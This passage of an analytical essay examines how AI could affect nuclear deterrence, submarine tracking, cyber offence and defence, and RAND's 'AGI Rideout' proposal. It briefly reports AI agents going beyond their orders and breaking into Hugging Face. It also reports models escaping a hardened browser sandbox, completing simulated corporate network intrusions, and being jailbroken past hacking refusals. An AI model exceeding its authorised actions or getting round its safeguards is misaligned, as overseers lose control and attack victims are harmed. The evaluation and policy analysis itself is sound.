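Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the chance for each submarine is 99%, the chance of destroying all ten is about 90%.

But the outcomes would probably not be independent, because the submarines may share a design and the attacker would use the same sensors and software against all of them. In the extreme case, the method works against every submarine or none, so a 90% chance of destroying each submarine is also a 90% chance of destroying all ten.

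The last column of the table applies the deterrence condition from the first section, with the same invented figures for identification (0.99), willingness to retaliate (0.9) and damage (1,000). It assumes that one surviving submarine can do all of that damage. Deterrence holds if the expected damage from retaliation exceeds the attacker's gain of 100.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Relation between outcomes | Chance that none survives | Expected cost of attacking |
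|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Independent | 35% | 580 |
| 99% | Independent | 90% | 85 |
| 90% | All or nothing | 90% | 89 |

A weakness shared by all the submarines therefore harms deterrence about as much as a tenfold cut in each one's chance of survival. A navy can reduce the danger by varying its submarines' designs, patrol areas and communications, but a small fleet allows less variation. Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, normally keeps only one submarine on patrol, so an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying a given submarine would have a 90% chance of complete success.

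### What an attacker would need

Submarines are only part of most arsenals. The United States also has missiles in silos and on bombers, while Russia and China have launchers on large trucks. An attacker would have to deal with all of these at once, and AI might help in several ways.

| Use of AI | What would have to work | How completely |
|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data | Software picks faint traces of submarines out of the ocean's noise | Every submarine, at the same moment |
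| Underwater drones | Drones follow submarines without losing them | Every submarine, until the strike |
| Finding mobile launchers | Software locates trucks before they move again | Every truck, or areas small enough to bomb |
| Disabling command systems | Hackers or weapons stop launch orders from getting through | Every channel, until the attacker has destroyed the weapons |
| Missile defence | Interceptors tell warheads from decoys and hit them | Nearly every surviving warhead |

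A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine can leave a wake that satellite radar detects under some conditions. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) says that satellites that measure depth with pulses of light could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. AI could combine data from these sensors with sonar and intercepted communications. A defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least twenty years.

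Stefanick's twenty years is less reassuring if AI speeds up research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which progress in undersea sensing becomes ten times faster from 2030. Those twenty years would then pass in two, and by 2040 the field would have advanced by a century. Sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the service life of the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines before that submarine was first deployed. The scenario is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and faster research could also make submarines quieter.

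An attacker has to keep tracking a submarine after finding it, because it moves. Pimpale thinks only underwater drones could do this consistently. Most current drones have little endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. They would be more useful at narrow passages. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. But the Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all, and Russia and China can now protect their submarines by keeping them near home.

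Mobile missile launchers are easier targets for AI than submarines. China parades them through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs to train software on, and American satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine. In most published models, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard every area where a launcher might be. If there are 100 launchers and each takes 20 warheads to hit, the attacker needs 2,000 warheads. If better software cuts the search area to a tenth, it needs 200. The defender can use simple countermeasures, such as putting nets over roads, deploying dummy launchers and driving faster. In a crisis, it could also shoot down satellites, which would be much more provocative.

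The American nuclear command network has more than 150 separate systems, by Lalwani's count. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, which might survive even a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy thinks AI would most plausibly help an attacker through hacking, chiefly by delaying retaliation while the attacker hunts for weapons. But hackers would probably need lasting access to the network, which the victim might discover, and they could not test their software on the real target. Even cutting communications might not stop retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

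### The price of a shield

Missile defence would make the other tasks easier, since the attacker would not have to destroy every weapon before launch. But warheads are hard to intercept because they travel at about twenty times the speed of sound among cheap decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

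Pimpale thinks AI could weaken countries' ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so an attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI automated most engineering and paperwork, an interceptor might cost only $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. The leading country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with the satellites and drones to find submarines. He also expects accurate, low-yield warheads to reduce first-strike deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral restraint on launching such a strike.

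The example requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall for military hardware. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, even before the rival added decoys. His evidence suggests that even a tenfold fall would be difficult. At the two space-launch companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two thirds of spending, so if AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. He replies that components would get cheaper too. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He also assumes that the lagging country's costs stay the same, which is doubtful if open-weight models remain only months behind the best closed ones.

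### Fearon's argument

James Fearon makes the most detailed case that AI will not overcome these obstacles. His chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" appeared in September 2025 in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from present models to superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on AI progress stopping soon.

Following Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons protect it well against invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and Schelling's competition in risk-taking to an auction, which a weaker state can win if it cares more. AI-driven growth would make a state stronger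 in a conventional war, but its rival could still compete in risk-taking unless the state could disarm it or block its retaliation.

He objects to assuming that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, and calls such arguments "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI had such powers, no defence would help, and racing to get them would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. Some limits seem safe to assume. If a general chooses his plan by tossing a coin in private, AI cannot know the result before he gives the order. It also can't calculate whether a particular war will turn nuclear, because too many relevant facts are hidden. Even a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, training, and agreement among people who want different things.

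A disarming strike would run into all these limits. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform correctly in an operation nobody has tried. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run, but they could not rehearse the destruction of another country's arsenal. AI could produce better simulations, but their assumptions might be wrong and could not be checked against a real attack. For illustration, if 1,000 steps were all essential and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the operation would succeed about 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it would succeed about 90% of the time. The attacker would have to know which reliability figure was right before launching.

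Fearon also expects the intended victim to respond, for example by disconnecting its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, it could move them to a large lake. Fearon relays a suggestion of Lake Superior, Baikal or Qinghai. A country facing perfect missile defences could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, already reflects Russian worries about American missile defence.

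Fearon's argument is persuasive about a planned attack in peacetime. A leader would need extraordinary confidence to risk several cities, and Fearon gives good reasons why AI could not provide it. The argument is weaker if the victim has too little time to respond, because he repeatedly assumes well-prepared forces. He concedes that AI might improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and that making those forces safe again could be dangerous. Some of his remedies certainly would be dangerous, such as hiding nuclear bombs in an adversary's cities. A government that found one might well treat it as the start of a war.

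### Deception

AI can also help hide weapons. The Modern War Institute essay describes how both armies in Ukraine use decoys that copy the look, heat and radar signature of real equipment. A navy could similarly use underwater drones that change their signatures to imitate a missile submarine. Suppose ten submarines hide among 90 such drones, and the attacker's software recognises nine in ten submarines but mistakes one in ten drones for a submarine. It will flag nine submarines and nine drones, and miss one submarine.

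AI could insert fake pictures into satellite feeds or imitate officers in the chain of command. The RAND analyst Edward Geist calls such systems "fog-of-war machines" in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. In a review with the same title, Karadeniz (2025) explains that they combine methods including deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. Geist concludes that no amount of surveillance will give a military total awareness.

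According to Fearon, Geist also makes the stronger claim that combining the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. Intractability results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and computers often find good approximations. But a good approximation may not be enough for an attacker who must find every submarine.

Hendrycks and colleagues list Geist's fog-of-war machine as a possible superweapon because an attacker could use it to hide its intentions. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites it as a reason to think nuclear deterrence may hold. Both could be right, since the defender has the easier task if it only needs to keep one submarine hidden, but an attacker could use the same methods to confuse the defender's early warning. The Modern War Institute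 essay predicts that the resulting uncertainty will encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying, but also make governments less willing to strike first.

### The case that superintelligence could disarm a rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks missile submarines would not save the deterrent of a country that falls far enough behind in AI. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into the rival's territory and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough, or perhaps only months if AI improved itself very quickly.

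His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of twenty or thirty years and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He also cites an Iranian attack in 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of some 300 missiles. Neither case involved nuclear weapons. The coalition could lose 292 people and still win easily, but if an attacker stopped 99% of 1,500 nuclear warheads, 15 would still get through.

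Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious. They say that a "transparent ocean", the ability to locate every mobile launcher, or an effective missile shield might undo mutual assured destruction, and that there are probably superweapons no one can yet foresee. This last possibility is hard to dispute or plan for, and Fearon points out that it supports stopping AI development at least as well as it supports winning the race.

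Speed is the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's case. Most of Fearon's countermeasures would take years, and if a rival's weapons made decades' worth of progress in that time, a government might prepare for an attack that was already out of date. But the attacker would also need to build drones and satellites, in numbers its rivals would almost certainly notice. Hacking would require much less construction, and Winter-Levy finds its effect on nuclear command systems hardest to assess. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the conclusion about deterrence.

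### A dilemma for racing

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, turn this disagreement into a dilemma. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the country that wins the race to build it will not rule the world, because its rivals can still destroy that country. If AGI threatens deterrence, the race endangers everyone, including the winner. Countries that expected to lose their deterrent would take desperate measures to keep it. They might let more people order a launch, or build systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly sends a code to stop them. A weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter.

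The dilemma draws one conclusion if deterrence survives and another if it fails, but neither always follows. Deterrence could survive while the winner gained nearly everything short of its rivals' own territory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance", as opposed to a "strategic monopoly", which would also overcome nuclear deterrence. Goldstein and Salib partly concede the point, since they expect an AGI superpower to win proxy wars and doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. That might be tolerable to Americans but not to people in Taiwan. Fearon would answer that a losing state can still raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough, so the winner's gains would depend partly on its rivals' resolve.

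The other half of the dilemma assumes that the threatened states have time to react. If the winner of the AI race disarmed them without warning, they would not have time to build an automatic launch system, and the winner would dominate. Aschenbrenner could accept that this would be terrible for the losers and argue that it is a reason to win. But a government could hardly count on such a surprise, because rivals who took superintelligence seriously would start preparing during the race.

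Deterrence could also fail for some countries and not others. A country leading in AI might be able to destroy Britain's one patrolling submarine but not America's fleet. Or two rivals might each become able to disarm the other, so that neither had won the race and whichever struck first would survive. This is the worst possibility for anyone hoping for a balance among AI powers, because the powers would be equal and both in danger.

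### Believing in a first strike

Karl Mueller warned about the fear of a disarming strike that is in fact impossible, and an example with invented figures shows how that fear could start a war. Suppose a country in a crisis expects to lose 1,000 if its rival strikes first and nothing if neither side strikes. If it believes the rival's forces are secure, it might expect to lose 950 by striking first, because most of the retaliation would still arrive. Striking then makes sense only if it thinks the rival is more than 95% likely to strike. If it comes to believe that AI has reduced its losses from striking first to 300, the threshold falls to 30%, even if the AI doesn't work. The rival may also guess that the country believes this, which gives the rival a reason to strike first too.

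This weakens the reassurance Fearon takes from the lack of testing. If advisers told an American president that software had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, he would probably doubt them, as Lalwani suggests, and that doubt would discourage him from attacking. But Chinese leaders could not be certain that the software was wrong, and they might fear that the president would trust it too much. Fearon agrees that mutual fear in an intense crisis is a greater danger than a planned strike, and recommends making retaliatory forces more secure.

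The fear could change behaviour long before anyone had built the weapons. Pimpale expects worried governments to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as sensors indicate an attack. They might also attack satellites or the computing that a rival's AI depends on. RAND had already raised a similar concern when it announced a study in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018). It considered AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take apocalyptic risks.

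Horowitz (2026) suggests that the more confident nuclear states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed, though he says it is too early to be sure. If he is right, a country that learns to track its rival's submarines may push the rival to automate more of its launch procedures.

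## Automated hacking and the advantage of attack

Of the threats to nuclear command systems, Sam Winter-Levy found hacking the hardest to assess. The same hacking skills work against hospitals, banks and power companies, most of which are far less protected. If AI makes it easier to attack computers than to defend them, rivals who are afraid to attack each other's missiles could still do each other serious harm.

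### Who gains from striking first

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that war is more likely when attack is easier than defence, because a state can then hardly protect itself without acquiring the means to conquer its neighbours. This makes the security dilemma severe. The dilemma is milder when defence is easier, since a state can fortify its border without alarming anybody.

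Jervis separated two questions. One is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar that an attacker spends, which mainly affects arms races. The other is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait, which mainly affects crises. In 1914 the European powers believed that whoever moved first would win, so they rushed to attack. They learned only after the war had started that trenches and machine guns favored the defender.

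Their mistake supports a common objection to the theory, that nobody can measure the balance between offence and defence. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, replied by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. That definition suits a war over land, but in hacking, "offence-defence balance" can also refer to how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out. It concludes that asking which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, since the goal is to help defenders either way. This is sensible advice for engineers, but anyone who hopes for a stable balance among AI powers still needs to know which side AI is helping.

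Waltz and others credit nuclear weapons with preventing war, which seems to contradict the theory because no defence can reliably protect a city from them. The explanation is that arsenals, unlike cities, are easier to defend than to attack. A country can usually hide or protect its weapons for less than it costs to find them, so each side can expect retaliation if it attacks.

Hacking has no equivalent of this assured retaliation. As in the earlier sabotage example, the victim keeps its missiles but is unlikely to use them, and hacking the attacker in return might fail or do little damage.

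An advantage for attackers might not always make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because then they need large arsenals to deter each other and any war is long. A very large advantage for attack makes war likely but short, with relatively small losses. However, a loser with nuclear weapons could respond to a quick defeat by escalating.

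### A search for 100 flaws

AI lets both attackers and defenders do more work. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits when both sides invest more. Their model of hacking concerns zero days, software flaws known to an attacker but not to the people who could fix them.

Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can then expect to have this many zero days:

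**min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N**

The "min" terms only prevent either side from finding more flaws than exist. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the defender will on average find one of the attacker's ten, leaving the attacker with nine. The table gives the result for other levels of effort.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days if the attacker finds as many | Zero days if the attacker finds twice as many (up to 100) |
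|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 30 | 21 | 42 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 70 | 21 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, because they rarely find the same flaws. Once the defender has found half of the flaws, more searching helps the defender. By the time the defender has found 90, an attacker who works much harder gains only one extra zero day. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole front.

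Missiles are different. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, then about 10 missiles out of 100 get through, or 100 out of 1,000. Investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the defender can't build enough interceptors to stop every missile. So in the long run, hacking could favour defence more than missile warfare does.

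But the defender has to find almost every flaw. An attacker may need only one zero day, and when each side has found 90 flaws it has nine on average, as many as when each had found ten. The expected number falls below one only when the defender has found 99. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively only if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

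After finding a flaw, defenders also have to fix it on every affected system. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the optimistic half of the result matters only if organisations invest in defence. Suppose both sides have found 90 flaws, but a hospital has installed only four fifths of the patches. It is protected against 72 flaws, and the attacker can expect about 25 of its 90 to work there. That is as bad for the hospital as the attacker's peak in the table.

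The defender could benefit sooner if both sides search with similar AI tools, because they will tend to find the same flaws, and the attacker can't use a flaw the defender has fixed. A head start could also help. If the defender has found 90 flaws by the time the attacker has found 50, the attacker has five zero days instead of the 25 it would have if both had found 50. An AI company can create this head start by giving defenders early access to a new model, though it will last only until open-weight models catch up.

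Jervis's second question is whether to strike first. By speeding up defence, AI could increase the pressure to do so, making a crisis more dangerous even though computers in general become safer. If defenders find a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, an attacker's stock of zero days halves in about seven months. If they find a tenth each day, it halves in a week, and a government that had been saving its zero days for a war would have to use them quickly or lose them.

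### From a weak network to a stronger one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced some of the best public evidence on what AI attackers can do. It compared open and closed models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that runs from reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

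In May, AISI published further results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and in December it reported on a harder network called Zero Energy.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
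| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones, since a rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. Its three successes in ten attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had previously beaten, are clearer evidence of progress. GPT-5.5's score had also changed by one success, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's earlier count as two of ten.

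AISI also measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them, and estimates the longest tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI does not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure how much better they are.

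In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for hacking, the first of its models to reach it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. In tests by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath. Irregular, a company that evaluated the model with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose both the threshold and most of the evidence, so the label alone would not prove much.

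Zero Energy provides a more independent check because, unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no route through the network. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. The models had to recover the password data of the research network's chief administrator. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

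### What real defenders add

The Last Ones has no security staff and few of the tools that a well-run company would use, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy adds automatic protection on each computer, but no people or AI systems respond to an attack. AISI also turned off one of Windows' main password protections, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI acknowledged that this amounted to starting from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

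Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists his advice, which includes fixing flaws within hours rather than days, though few hospitals or town councils could do that.

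Real attackers often don't need Astra's skills. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the intruders the NCSC has seen using autonomous AI tools since September were exploiting weak passwords and similar lapses, not zero days or even known flaws that nobody had patched. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, which include phishing and the misuse of genuine accounts. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing for later work, so their model does not cover much of what goes wrong in practice. Their idea of gaps still applies, since a weakness that was harmless for years because nobody had time to look for it becomes dangerous when software can find it in minutes.

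Researchers have measured how AI helps defenders less than how it helps attackers. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest between automated defence systems. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. During OpenAI's tests, Astra discovered two zero days in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and OpenAI said it was reporting them to the maintainers.

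These counts can't show how close defenders are to the favourable end of the table, because nobody knows the total number of flaws. Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of the total. If one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 50 and they have 20 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20, or 100. If they have only two in common, the estimate is 1,000, and the defender has found less than a tenth of them. Searches that use similar AI models would overlap more because the models find the same kinds of flaws, so the estimate would be too low and the software would look safer than it is.

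### Biological attack

Defence against disease is much slower than defence against hacking. A company can send a software patch to millions of computers in a day, but the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and producing and giving billions of doses took longer. A head start in AI may also help defenders less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that finds attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. So far, though, there is little evidence that AI helps beginners in the laboratory. A randomised trial published in February 2026 gave 153 novices a series of tasks like those needed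 to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI models completed the main tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The trial did not test trained biologists, and it cannot rule out a modest benefit to novices from the mid-2025 models it used or a larger one from newer models.

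### Denial and constant contest

In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and judged 80 of them nationally significant, but none led to a war. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in 2017 that deterrence is the wrong strategy for this kind of conflict. Deterrence succeeds when the enemy does nothing, but on connected networks someone is always attempting an attack. States keep each intrusion too small to justify a military response and let the gains add up.

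The deterrence condition shows why this works. Suppose each small intrusion is worth 1 to the attacker. The victim identifies half the intruders and retaliates against one in ten of those, doing 10 units of damage each time. The expected damage to the attacker is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.5 per intrusion, so the intrusion is worthwhile, and a thousand of them bring a net gain of 500. In the earlier sabotage example, the victim was better at identifying attackers and more willing to retaliate, so one large attack worth 100 carried expected damage of 128 and was not worthwhile. A threat can therefore deter the large attack while the attacker gains five times what that attack was worth from small ones.

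If the threat of punishment will not stop small attacks, a state can try to make them fail. This is called deterrence by denial, and MAIM would direct it at AI projects. But the cheaper an attempt becomes, the better the defence has to be. Suppose breaking into a company would be worth $100,000 to a criminal. If each attempt costs $168, the price of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, the criminal profits on average from trying unless the chance of success is below about 0.17%. The real cost would be higher, because the criminal would have to get around the model's safeguards and might get caught.

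AI companies can make it harder to use their models for hacking. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that try to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time, so OpenAI also has to watch for people who keep trying. It cannot watch people who run an open-weight model themselves.

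Fischerkeller and Harknett wanted states to go further and counter attackers continuously by hunting for them, exposing their tools and disrupting their operations at the source. US Cyber Command adopted this approach in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement". During that November's congressional elections, it reportedly cut off the internet access of a Russian company that spread propaganda online. Russian interference continued, but the strategy can succeed by reducing the harm without stopping every attempt.

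Joseph Nye, another political scientist, had argued shortly before that deterrence can still work in part. He counted denial as a form of deterrence, along with the risks that an attacker may hurt itself if it depends on the victim's economy and may lose its reputation if it breaks a widely accepted norm. He noted that governments do not deter every crime either, yet nobody concludes that punishment is useless. He thought that whether deterrence works depends on whom a state is trying to deter, from what and by what means.

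The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Nye can explain why no great power has shut down another's electricity supply in peacetime, and Fischerkeller and Harknett can explain why the same powers keep breaking into each other's networks. AI makes the division between large and small attacks harder to maintain. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals. A state that could carry out thousands of minor intrusions in a day might do as much damage as one major attack would, without committing the act its rival had threatened to punish.

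Constant contest also requires each side to operate inside the other's networks while staying within unwritten limits. Human hackers can learn those limits from experience and obey them, but AI agents may go beyond their orders, as those that broke into Hugging Face did. A government that found such an agent in its power grid would have to decide whether it was there to spy, to prepare for war, or by mistake.

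## The AGI Rideout proposal

In an April 2026 paper, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND argue that the United States should be able to absorb an attack on its AI industry, or a surprise from a rival's new weapons, and still have choices afterwards. They extend an idea from network defense to the whole AI race. A country whose networks are under constant attack cannot prevent every intrusion, but it can try to ensure that none does lasting damage. Their strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. In RAND's 2026 interview *AGI Rideout*, Mueller compares the race to shooting the rapids, where much of the task is to survive. He says governments have limited influence over the speed of the technology and cannot see far ahead.

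The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a country with a secure second-strike capability could ride out an attack before responding. Rideout is based on this ability to withstand an attack, whereas MAIM is based on the Cold War threat to do harm.

### How nuclear forces became harder to destroy

In the early 1950s, American bombers would have fought a nuclear war largely from overseas bases within easy reach of Soviet aircraft. A RAND study led by Albert Wohlstetter found that a surprise attack could destroy most of them on the ground, and the Air Force decided to keep the bombers at home and use the foreign bases mainly for refuelling. By 1960 about a third of its bombers could take off within 15 minutes. The Air Force soon kept some in the air at all times with nuclear weapons on board, a practice that crashes in Spain and Greenland helped end in 1968. These measures protected the bombers,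 but decision-makers still had to get most of them off the ground before an attack arrived.

Submarines and underground silos removed much of that hurry. The first Polaris missile submarine went on patrol in 1960, and the first Minuteman missiles entered service in 1962, in silos several miles apart. In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs two missiles to be sure of destroying a base or a silo. If the victim has 200 bombers at 20 bases, the attacker can destroy them all with 40 missiles. If the victim instead has 200 missiles in separate silos, the attacker needs 400 missiles, so it no longer gains by striking first.

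This was a choice, and other options had powerful supporters. The Kennedy administration sped up Polaris and Minuteman, declined to build a fleet of new B-70 bombers, and phased out the older Atlas missiles, which crews had to fuel just before launch. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, even suggested in a 1962 interview that the balance might be more stable once the Soviet Union also had forces that could survive a first strike.

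By the late 1960s both countries had such forces, and Mueller says that crises became less intense as a result. The timing is consistent with his claim, but the United States had these forces first, and the years before the Soviet Union caught up were the most dangerous of the Cold War. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 at least partly because his long-range forces were few and exposed. An AI strategy that made one country safe years before its rival could provoke something similar. The protection also did not last without help. In the 1970s both sides deployed missiles with several warheads, and 134 missiles with three warheads each could destroy the 200 silos in the example.

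### The measures

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy has two parts. The first is to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, including its data centres, chip supply, power and staff. Mueller had already set out the main ways to protect it in his 2025 chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The table follows his list and adds some examples and drawbacks.

| Measure | Attack it addresses | Drawback |
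|---|---|---|
| Active defences | Missiles, drones or intruders on their way to a target | The attacker can choose an unguarded target |
| Concealment and decoys | Attacks that depend on knowing where to aim | Rivals cannot tell what the country is doing |
| Hardening | Attacks that reach the target | Concrete does not stop hackers, and neither concrete nor software protects researchers from assassins or bribes |
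| Spare capacity at several sites, some in allied countries | The loss of some sites | Duplicate spending and less efficient work |
| The means to rebuild | Long interruptions | Expensive equipment sits idle |
| Better attribution | Covert attacks | Very little, in Mueller's view |

The second part is to develop countermeasures to a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an assessment on an anonymous blog, says the paper proposes a Strategic AI Response Agency to produce these countermeasures quickly and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for new threats. Both would work with the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office. The assessment questions whether new agencies would speed anything up, since in the past they have often added delays and disputes over who is in charge.

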